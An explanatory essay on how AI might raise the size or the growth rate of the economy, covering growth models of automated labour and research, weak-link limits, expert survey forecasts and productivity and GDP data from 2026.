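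The best defence of the method is that it may be enough for a ten-year forecast. Discoveries take years to become products, and firms take more years to adopt them. Even if AI immediately raised productivity growth from 1.5% to 1.95% by speeding up research, after ten years the economy would be only 4.5% larger than it would otherwise have been, compared with 18% from the one-time gain. The faster growth would take about 37 years to add as much, so someone planning a five-year budget can reasonably ignore it.

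The formula leaves out the new ideas that AI will help people find, which is harder to justify over a full decade. Aghion now treats 0.68 points a year as a minimum, according to 陈 (2026), in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He adds at least 0.4 points for these new ideas, more than a third of his total of 1.08. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) also found suggestive evidence that generative AI is an "invention of a method of invention", a tool that makes research more productive.

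The defence also assumes that AI only makes human researchers somewhat faster. If AI took over most of their work within the decade, the growth the formula omits could exceed the gain it includes.

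## Working out when AI raises the growth rate itself

A lasting rise in the growth rate requires a feedback loop in which more output leads to faster growth. The economy has two possible loops, because part of each year's output goes into new machines and part pays for research. Both loops are weak today because they need people, and families no longer have more children when output rises. A builder with one driver, for example, gets little from a second excavator. AI could raise the growth rate by replacing people in production, in research or in both.

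### Machines that do the workers' jobs

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they revised in 2025, reviewed what happens when machines can do everything workers do. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output, so output is roughly proportional to the capital stock. Each year the economy invests a fraction s of its output Y and loses a fraction d of its capital K to wear and obsolescence. Dividing the change in capital by the capital stock gives

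growth of output = s × (Y/K) − d

Jones and Tonetti assume that the American economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year and has capital worth 2.5 years of output. The economy then produces 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, and the formula gives growth of 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Replacing the workers would let the economy grow without more people or better technology, but no faster than it does today. Growth would speed up only if the machines produced more per dollar or people saved more.

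| Output per year from a dollar of capital | Growth if people save 20% | Growth if people save 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% | 11% |
| $0.80 | 11% | 27% |
| $1.75 | 30% | 65% |

At today's saving rate, growth of 30% requires machines that produce output worth their purchase price in about seven months. The growth rate stays constant only if technology does not improve. If output per dollar of capital rose by 2% a year, it would double in 35 years, and growth in the 20% column would rise from 3% to 11% and keep rising.

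Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how cheap the machines would have to be. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI that does one person's work costs no more than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu put the AI's cost at about $15,000, the price of enough chips to match one estimate of the human brain's computing power. People would then have to save 20% of output, which Western countries have often done. If the AI cost $50,000, people would have to save 46%. The $15,000 figure is based on software as efficient as the brain and doesn't include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that depreciation is far below 30% a year, which is doubtful for chips that go out of date within a few years.

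*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers AI with a body, a $100,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. Because the robot can work almost around the clock, it does about five times as much work, worth $250,000 a year. It costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in less than six months. But this calculation uses today's wages, which robots would drive down in the jobs they took, so it fits the first robots better than those added once robots are common.

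Their other example doesn't depend on wages. Suppose automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years. If three-quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as growth in industrial output, not GDP. GDP could grow more slowly, because goods that become very cheap also become a smaller part of the economy.

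Natural resources would set some limit. Trammell and Korinek note that resources receive less than 5% of income, and that people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface. They show that if the supply of resources is fixed but their share of income stays constant, growth settles at

growth of output = growth of TFP / income share of the fixed factor

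Labour is the main input that investment cannot expand today, and it receives about two-thirds of income. TFP growth of 1% a year therefore raises output per person by about 1.5% a year. If machines replaced labour and resources received 5% of income, the same TFP growth would raise output by 20% a year. Growth would slow again if resources became so scarce that their share of income rose.

Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation doesn't need a sudden fall in the cost of machines. If someone can build machines that do all work at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. But if the machines cost 50 times too much today and wages grow by 2% a year, that would take about 200 years.

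Fast automation could also produce a burst of growth that doesn't last. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive when world output in one year is at least 30% above its previous peak. Automating a large part of the economy within a few years could meet that definition through a large enough level effect, even if growth then returned to normal.

### AI that does research

Growth economists often describe research with an idea equation:

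growth of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is productivity, R is research effort and c is a constant. In the simplest version λ is 1, so growth is proportional to research effort times A^(−β). The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as productivity rises. A value of λ below 1 allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working at once usually discover less than twice as much.

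MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4, based on estimates for the American economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With these values, doubling productivity while research effort stays the same cuts growth by about four-fifths. Steady growth therefore requires research effort to keep increasing. Productivity then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so if effort grows by 4% a year, productivity grows by 1.25% a year.

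| Research effort | Productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Stops growing | Fades from 1.25% towards zero |
| Grows by 4% a year | Steady at 1.25% |
| Jumps tenfold once, then grows by 4% a year | Jumps to 7%, then fades back to 1.25% |
| Grows by 40% a year | Climbs to 12.5% and stays there |

A one-time tenfold increase in the number of researchers therefore has a level effect, leaving productivity about twice as high as it would otherwise have been. A data centre full of AI scientists permanently raises the growth rate only if the amount of research it does keeps growing faster than human research did.

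MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will speed up growth. They asked what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. At 1.25% a year, a century of progress raises productivity about 3.5-fold. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at once, then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace as further progress gets harder, for a total increase of about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year after AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

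This leaves a huge margin, but its size depends on how much research can be done in parallel. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and drug trials take time however many scientists there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse tried an alternative equation, suggested by Trammell, in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much research then raises productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, assuming ideas don't get any harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear if ideas do get harder to find.

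### When the research loop sustains itself

If AI does the research, output can pay for more of it. Suppose AI replaces researchers but production still needs workers. Computing power for research then grows roughly in line with productivity, so A can stand in for R in the idea equation:

growth of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth rises over time if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and fades if λ is smaller. Bloom and colleagues' estimates put λ/β at only about a third for the whole economy. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a growing population, automating research alone raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew 1% a year, productivity growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

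The ratio may be higher for AI because AI companies can copy their best model, whereas the average ability of researchers has probably fallen as more people have gone into research. Estimates that correct for this put the ratio at about 0.6, which would raise long-run growth from 0.6% to 1.5%.

AI could also cause a long but temporary boom. According to Trammell and Korinek, software as capable and efficient as the brain would let the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Information-processing equipment still takes less than 2% of American GDP, so spending on it could rise many times over, but that spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

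The loop becomes much stronger if machines also replace labour in production, because each improvement then leads to more capital as well as more research. Growth accelerates when

λ/β + capital's exponent > 1

where capital's exponent is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. It is about a third today. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/β to be 0.32, so the exponent would have to exceed 0.68. On that arithmetic, explosive growth doesn't require machines to do everything, only to take over about half of labour's present role. The catch is that the equation assumes machines can always make up for a shortage of workers in the remaining jobs.

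Firms' incentives may also limit how much AI speeds up growth. An inventor earns money from a new process only until somebody finds a better one. If improvements arrived faster and faster, each would be profitable for a shorter time, and firms might stop paying for them well before research reached its technical limit.

### Probabilities from 2021 to 2025

In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson found growth above 30% a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu report that he put the probability at 30% if people develop sufficiently advanced AI. He also considered stagnation highly plausible, because the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth slows. In the most comprehensive expert survey he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey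 had no questions about advanced AI, and it showed the experts growth rates only for the twentieth century.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow down. Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities. These estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things. Davidson's 30% is conditional on advanced AI being developed, while Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate includes the chance that it never is. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate is about technological progress, not GDP.

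By 2025, national statistics had not shown whether AI would raise the growth rate itself. In their revision, Trammell and Korinek found that growth was not speeding up and that machines and workers still complemented each other. But they point out that a growth explosion that began in research would produce few early signs in economic data, so the lack of such signs is weak evidence against one.

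### AI research that improves AI

Most of the 2026 work is about one kind of research, the development of AI itself. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimated an over 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement.

The loop is unusually direct in this case because a new method that halves the computation an AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the idea equation to software and reaches the familiar condition that λ must exceed β. One review that Trammell and Korinek cite found that the computation needed for a given AI ability has roughly halved every year, while the number of AI researchers has grown at a slightly lower rate. This implies a ratio of λ to β slightly above 1 for software,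 compared with a third for the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek get a ratio of about 5 for computer chips.

With a ratio this close to 1, a small error in the estimate can change whether progress speeds up or slows down. If λ is 0.75, each doubling of efficiency makes progress about 11% faster when β is 0.6 but about 10% slower when β is 0.9. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may also have come from more data and more computing power for experiments.

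Improving AI's efficiency is also different from improving its ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI systems doing research, and finds that the acceleration cannot last without these gains. More capable AI can take over more tasks, but ideas still get harder to find for a fixed number of AI systems, as they would for a fixed number of people.

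Money can strengthen a feedback loop that is too weak on its own. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), this already happens within individual AI companies and could speed up AI progress before it has much effect on GDP. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this financial loop with the benefits that research in one field has for others. In its simulation, fully automating software research and adding 5% automation in other sectors leads to a "singularity", meaning infinite output in the model, within six years. The effect is much larger than in the earlier results for automating research alone, mainly because gains in software and chips now reinforce each other and spread to other fields.

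As with Roodman's curve, the six years shouldn't be read as a prediction of when output will become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that even a model of AI improving itself can reach infinity only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. If every new generation of AI takes at least a month to build, the process never reaches infinity, however large each improvement is. It could still grow faster than any exponential curve for a while.

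### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

The strongest case for a slow acceleration starts from the claim that an economy needs many different tasks and can't make up for a shortage of one with an abundance of another. A car factory with unlimited engines but no tyres sells no cars. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit output, whereas no task is essential if σ is 1 or more.

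The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 1/2. Let S be the amount of software, X the amount of everything else, and a and b constants:

1/Y = a/S + b/X

Similarly, if one stage of a journey takes 2% of the total time, travelling it infinitely fast saves only that 2%. In competitive markets, a/S makes up the same fraction of 1/Y as software does of GDP, about 2%. If software becomes infinitely plentiful, a/S drops to zero and 1/Y falls to 98% of its old value. Output is then multiplied by 1/0.98, a rise of about 2%.

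For any σ below 1, and a set of tasks with a share s of GDP, the same steps give

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which infinite software would raise GDP by less than 1%. They also apply the formula to all cognitive work that could be done remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% (the paper gives 18%).

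These figures hold everything outside the automated tasks fixed, so programmers whose work AI has taken over produce nothing else. If all the freed workers and machines moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s).

| σ | Infinite software | Infinite software, freed resources move | Infinite cognitive work | Infinite cognitive work, freed resources move |
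|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

The correction hardly changes the gain for software, but it turns a modest gain for cognitive work into a large one. That large gain assumes workers can switch jobs without becoming less productive, and few lawyers could become equally good electricians. In both cases, AI makes the economy larger without permanently raising its growth rate, as in any calculation with a fixed list of tasks.

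Computers are good evidence for weak links. Chips have improved enormously, yet a chart in Jones's May 2026 slides shows that information technology's share of the American economy has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985. Prices fell about as fast as quantities rose. If computers could easily have replaced other things, people would have spent a growing share of their income on them.

The same logic limits automated research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, unlimited computing power can raise research capacity by at most a factor of (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ)), where α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If σ is 0.3, AI that does 90% of the tasks raises capacity at most 27-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's factor of 600 would require AI to do almost 99% of the tasks, which is practically everything a researcher does, including laboratory work.

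### How slowly growth could explode

Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread in their model. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output helps produce more ideas. People get better at the tasks they still do by only 0.5% a year. Two simulations that start in 2020 differ mainly in how fast the machines improve.

In the scenario that continues the past pattern of American business, machine productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines will eventually do every task makes almost no difference for about 75 years.

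In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, though the 2040 figure in Jones's slides is 13%. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These dates already look too early, since American income per person has not grown by an average of 4% a year since 2020, but the process could begin later and follow a similar path.

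Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they can do every task, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In that case, AI would have made the economy much larger but left it growing more slowly than today. Jones and Tonetti suggest that caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten will need people for at least several decades.

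### Objections to the slow path

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in this model is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions. In reality, a task that holds back the whole economy would be extremely profitable to automate, so companies would direct research towards it. AI might also change the idea equation itself by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Estimates from the past 40 years or more cannot include such a change.

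Directed research seems the strongest of these objections, because the slow path depends on how long the last tasks resist automation. Coey's proposal to count AI agents as a separate stock of digital workers changes the result less, because machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely at a task. Digital workers help only if they can do the tasks that machines can't. Coey hasn't built an alternative model and grants that suggesting extensions is much easier than building one.

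*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, disputes the timing more than the economics. Its author expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and bases this on a prediction that robots will do general work about as well as a typical person around 2030. The author also expects AI to be more productive than people by then, even at the supposedly difficult tasks that economic growth requires.

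The post argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, but this is only partly right. If energy became the weak link, growth could continue because companies can build more power stations, whereas they can't produce more people. But a shortage of power stations would still slow growth until enough were built, and would slow it more if σ was low. The author expects energy limits of this kind.

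The disagreement is therefore largely about when robots will be able to do the remaining physical work. The post bases its forecast on AI's rapid progress at longer and longer computer tasks and assumes that this progress will carry over to physical ones. That assumption will be testable within a few years, unlike a forecast of the growth rate in 2075.

### From land to labour

The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for removing a limit of this kind. Bouscasse and colleagues found that much of its faster growth came from coal, which made production less dependent on land. Labour is a similar limit today, because investment can add machines but not people. If AI replaced labour as coal replaced land, capital could keep accumulating without running into a shortage of labour.

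The formula for growth with a fixed factor gives a rough size for the effect. In Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates, land's exponent in production fell from 0.54 to 0.29. If people and machines multiplied in step with output, productivity growth of 1% a year would have raised total output by about 1.9% a year before the change and 3.4% after it. Growth would have been about 1.9 times as fast with no faster progress in technology.

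Suppose AI reduced labour's exponent in the same proportion, from about 0.67 to 0.36. With TFP growth of 1%, growth of output per person would rise from 1.5% to 2.8%, still far below 30%. Explosive growth requires AI to reduce labour's exponent by a much larger proportion than coal reduced land's. That may be harder, because the economy uses labour in far more ways than it ever used farmland, or easier, because a general-purpose machine could take over many of those uses at once.

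In Britain, the modest rise in rents was the sign that land had lost importance. For AI, the corresponding sign would be a fall in labour's share of income. National figures will show little while AI is a small part of the economy, so it is better to look for this fall in the AI supply chain, from chip design and chipmaking equipment to data-centre construction and electricity.

If that whole chain needs few workers, AI companies can expand it mainly by reinvesting what it produces. If it needs many, every expansion requires more engineers and electricians, and their scarcity slows growth. Looking at AI companies alone would understate the need for workers. A data-centre operator might pay only 5% of its revenue in wages and the rest to suppliers. If half of the suppliers' revenue ultimately went to workers, labour's share of the operator's revenue would be about 52%.

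A low share wouldn't prove that AI was about to cause explosive growth, because it could reflect large profits from scarce chips. Explosive growth would also require the AI sector to become a large part of the economy. A share that kept falling as the chain expanded and profits returned to normal would be much stronger evidence. There has been little careful measurement so far. Trammell and Korinek say that unfinished work by one of them on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment found little sign of growth driven by machines making machines.

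### Why growth theory doesn't predict a factor of ten

None of these mechanisms points specifically to Cotra's tenfold acceleration. When machines replace labour and natural resources limit growth, how much growth speeds up depends on the resource share. For the same TFP growth, the economy would grow about 33 times as fast as today with a share of 2%, about 13 times as fast with 5%, and about 7 times as fast with 10%.

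Jones and Tonetti's model is even more sensitive. When the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the strength of the whole feedback loop comes down to one number, Φ. With a growing population and Φ below 1, long-run growth of income per person is

growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

They estimate Φ at 0.95 for the simulation based on past business automation. With population growth of 1% a year, economic growth would reach 19%, nearly ten times today's rate, but only after a very long time. If Φ were 0.8, economic growth would reach 4%, and if Φ were 0.98, it would reach 49%. If Φ were 1 or higher, growth would have no upper limit in the model. Nobody can measure Φ well enough to choose between these outcomes, so a forecaster who predicts growth of 20% to 30% needs evidence for the saving rate, the cost of machines and the tasks machines can do,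 as well as a theory in which growth accelerates.

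## Reading forecasts and economic data without confusing size with growth

Few published forecasts come with that much detail. A reader usually gets one number, such as "AI will add 1.5%", and has to work out what it measures. Five questions are usually enough:

1. Does the number refer to total output, output per person or output per hour of work?
2. What is the comparison: today's economy, a future without AI, or a future with the AI progress people already expect?
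3. Is it an annual growth rate, an addition to that rate in percentage points, or a cumulative gain?
4. If growth rises, how long does it stay high?
5. How capable does the forecast assume AI will be, and how likely does the forecaster think that is?

The "annual excess growth" column in Cunningham's table of forecasts is easy to misread. It lists 2.5 points for economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who assumed that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for a decade and calculated that GDP would then be almost 30% higher than without AI. The same column lists 18% for Korinek and Suh and 30% for a model from the research group Epoch. Those two figures are total growth rates, not additions to growth, and both depend on AI automating most or all work within about two decades. Ege Erdil, the Epoch model's lead author, doesn't expect the US economy to grow by 30% a year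 over the next ten years.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to answer all five questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or in policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. All the forecasts are for the United States.

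The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary calls the 69 economists "leading", but only two came from the list of Nobel laureates and similarly well-known names that the researchers had approached. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for any special interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the survey.

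The economists' median forecast is that total output will grow by 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, compared with 2.4% in the five years to 2025. The respondents also made forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid case, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, the economists gave this case a 14% chance.

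| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, all cases | Growth in 2025–2029, rapid progress | Growth in 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

With rapid AI progress, the economists' forecasts imply a US economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% larger than the $43.7 trillion they otherwise expect. The economy has grown by about the same proportion since 2016. But growth of 3.5% a year is only about 1.5 times the recent rate, and the US economy grew faster, by about 4% a year, from 1951 to 1973. The forecast therefore combines a large gain in size with a small acceleration. That acceleration would count as an industrial revolution if the threshold were a rise of about one percentage point, but it is far below Cotra's tenfold increase. No group's median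 forecast is close to 30%.

The 25% leaves out part of AI's effect, because it is measured against the future the economists expect, which already includes a good deal of AI progress. The forecast also looks more dramatic by other measures. With rapid progress, the economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They expect output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year, about twice as fast as now, and total factor productivity (TFP) by 2.5%, about 2.6 times as fast. The TFP increase is not far below the threefold rise at which AI starts to count as transformative under Brynjolfsson and his co-authors' definition. A journalist could therefore truthfully report that growth will rise by a half, double or nearly triple, depending on the measure.

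In the rapid case, the economists forecast slightly higher growth in the late 2040s than in the late 2020s, so they don't seem to expect a one-time gain that ends within a decade or so. They are very unsure, though, and their median 80% range for growth in 2045–2049 runs from 1% to 7%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the AI experts' answers for the rapid case, the combined forecast put the chance of growth reaching 10% a year at one in ten or more.

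Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among long-run forecasts was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Economists who expected little growth from very capable AI pointed to slow adoption, ageing populations, and shortages of power and chips. Understanding why two forecasts differ therefore requires comparing their assumptions about the economy as well as about AI.

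### Spending on data centres

GDP includes new equipment as soon as companies buy it, so an AI boom can raise GDP before AI has made anyone more productive. American companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how much this spending has enlarged it.

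Furman's answer is about 0.3%. Spending is 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumes that three-quarters of the extra money goes abroad. If a company buys $100 of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports, so GDP stays the same. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses, partly because of its assumptions, so the true figure may be larger.

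These are gains in the level of GDP. Spending is on course to reach 1.6% of GDP above trend by the end of 2026. If it stays there, GDP settles about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028, and the extra growth stops. To keep adding to growth this way, companies would have to keep increasing their spending as a share of GDP. If the boom ended and the share gains vanished, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the following year, though Furman leaves open whether that is the right prediction.

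The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. An annual rate is what a quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a year, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months. A single quarter means little because growth varies so much. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an early estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter of 2026.

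### Productivity in late 2026

Productivity is closer to what the forecasts predict. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the highest since 2020. The bureau first estimated 3.6%, and the revision of 1.3 percentage points is as large as the OECD's highest estimate of AI's annual contribution. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4%.

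Averages over several years are more informative. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. That is an improvement, but productivity growth has so far only returned to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2%.

In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson concludes that it is too early to tell whether AI has contributed to the faster growth. The faster growth began around mid-2022, when AI investment was still small. Productivity growth sped up more in the industries that use AI most, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. It became more than twice as strong when he left out retail, which had a large acceleration but used little AI, though he admits that dropping an inconvenient industry is poor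 statistics.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), however, says the pickup probably has causes older than generative AI, since most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Output per hour can also rise because firms work the same machines and staff harder. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a measure of TFP that removes this effect. That measure rose only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose about 2.5%. One year of TFP data is very noisy, but this figure is not evidence of a technology boom.

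By contrast, Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported a Stanford expert's view that companies had entered the "harvest phase" of the productivity J-curve, when earlier spending on training and reorganisation starts to raise output. This could be right, but the J-curve also makes productivity figures harder to interpret. Syverson's work with two co-authors found that official statistics can understate productivity for well over a decade after a new technology arrives. They then overstate it, because they don't count these investments as inputs once firms are using them. Part of any rapid productivity growth in the harvest phase would therefore be measurement error.

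Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports his July estimate that AI may have contributed about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year. Furman is still fairly optimistic and expects productivity growth to settle at about 2.5% a year, but not to reach the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

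### Faster AI than forecasters expected

AI itself has improved much faster than most people predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

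This is a good reason to raise the 14% chance of rapid progress, especially since the economists answered before most of that progress. But raising it changes their growth forecast only a little. If we treat their medians as averages, the economists expect growth of about 2.3% in the late 2040s without rapid progress and 3.5% with it. Giving rapid progress a 50% chance raises the overall forecast from 2.5% to about 2.9%, and even certainty raises it only to 3.5%. Anyone who forecasts much faster growth has to think the economists are wrong about how such AI would affect growth.

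Todd's evidence doesn't show that they are. He and most of the forecasters he scored had also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Revenue of $100 billion is very high for two young companies, but it equals about 0.3% of US GDP, and part of it replaces spending on other software and services. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to the rest of the economy if weak links, the tasks that are hardest to automate, limit growth. But few of the forecasters had imagined AI this capable so soon, so their correct prediction of an ordinary economy in 2026 is weak evidence about 2036.

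### How long growth data take to settle the matter

Productivity growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology, which limits how soon anyone can detect a change. As a rough rule,

years needed ≈ (2 × usual yearly variation / rise in growth)²

Suppose growth usually lands within about 1.5 points of its average.

| Rise in annual growth | Years needed to distinguish it from chance |
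|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 |
| 0.8 points | 14 |
| 1 point | 9 |
| 2 points | 2 to 3 |
| 5 points or more | 1 |

The rise since 2019 is 0.8 points, and it has lasted less than seven years, including a pandemic that badly distorted the figures.

Even a clear rise in growth doesn't show that AI has had a growth effect, because a level effect also raises growth while firms are adopting the technology. The difference appears only once adoption is nearly complete, when growth falls back if AI has had only a level effect. If adoption takes ten years and growth rises by one percentage point, it takes about nine more years to see whether growth has fallen back, or about two decades in all. In the last boom, American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, long enough for the rise to look permanent, and then its growth fell by about half.

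An explosion would be much easier to identify. At 30% growth instead of 3%, the economy would be twice as large after three years as it would otherwise have been. Very few calculations of a one-time gain produce anything that big, so a level effect would soon stop being a plausible explanation. The hard cases are the moderate ones, and most published forecasts are moderate. (If productivity grows by constant amounts, a lasting improvement also looks temporary in percentages, so it is worth checking the increments too.)

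### Signs that might come earlier

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, says that a general-purpose technology usually gets better and cheaper first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and jobs change last. Signs from the earlier stages arrive sooner but are less conclusive. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Sign | After a one-time gain | With a lasting acceleration | Years before it is informative |
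|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term interest rates | Higher for the next decade or so | Higher for distant decades too | None, if investors are right |
| Research output | Jumps, then grows as before | Keeps growing faster | 2 to 5 in software, 10 or more in medicine |
| Investment as a share of GDP | Rises, then falls back | Stays higher | 5 to 10 |
| Labour's share of income | Falls or holds, then settles | Keeps falling, if machines replace workers | 5 to 10 |

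Interest rates respond first because they depend on expectations. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. In the standard textbook model, an extra percentage point of growth per person raises inflation-adjusted interest rates by about one or two points. Rates for distant decades are the most useful because a permanent acceleration in growth would raise them, while a productivity boom that ends in 2036 would give investors little reason to demand more for lending between 2046 and 2056. Government deficits can also raise these rates, and investors' expectations may be wrong. Short-term rates are nearly useless here because, as Furman points out, data-centre spending raises them by adding demand to an economy already at full employment, whatever AI later does for productivity.

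Investment has to stay high for growth to stay high, because a faster-growing economy needs more new machines every year. With Jones and Tonetti's figures, an economy has to invest 20% of its output to grow by 3% a year, and has to keep investing 22.5% to keep growing by 4%. After a one-time gain, the investment share rises while firms build the extra capital and then returns to 20%.

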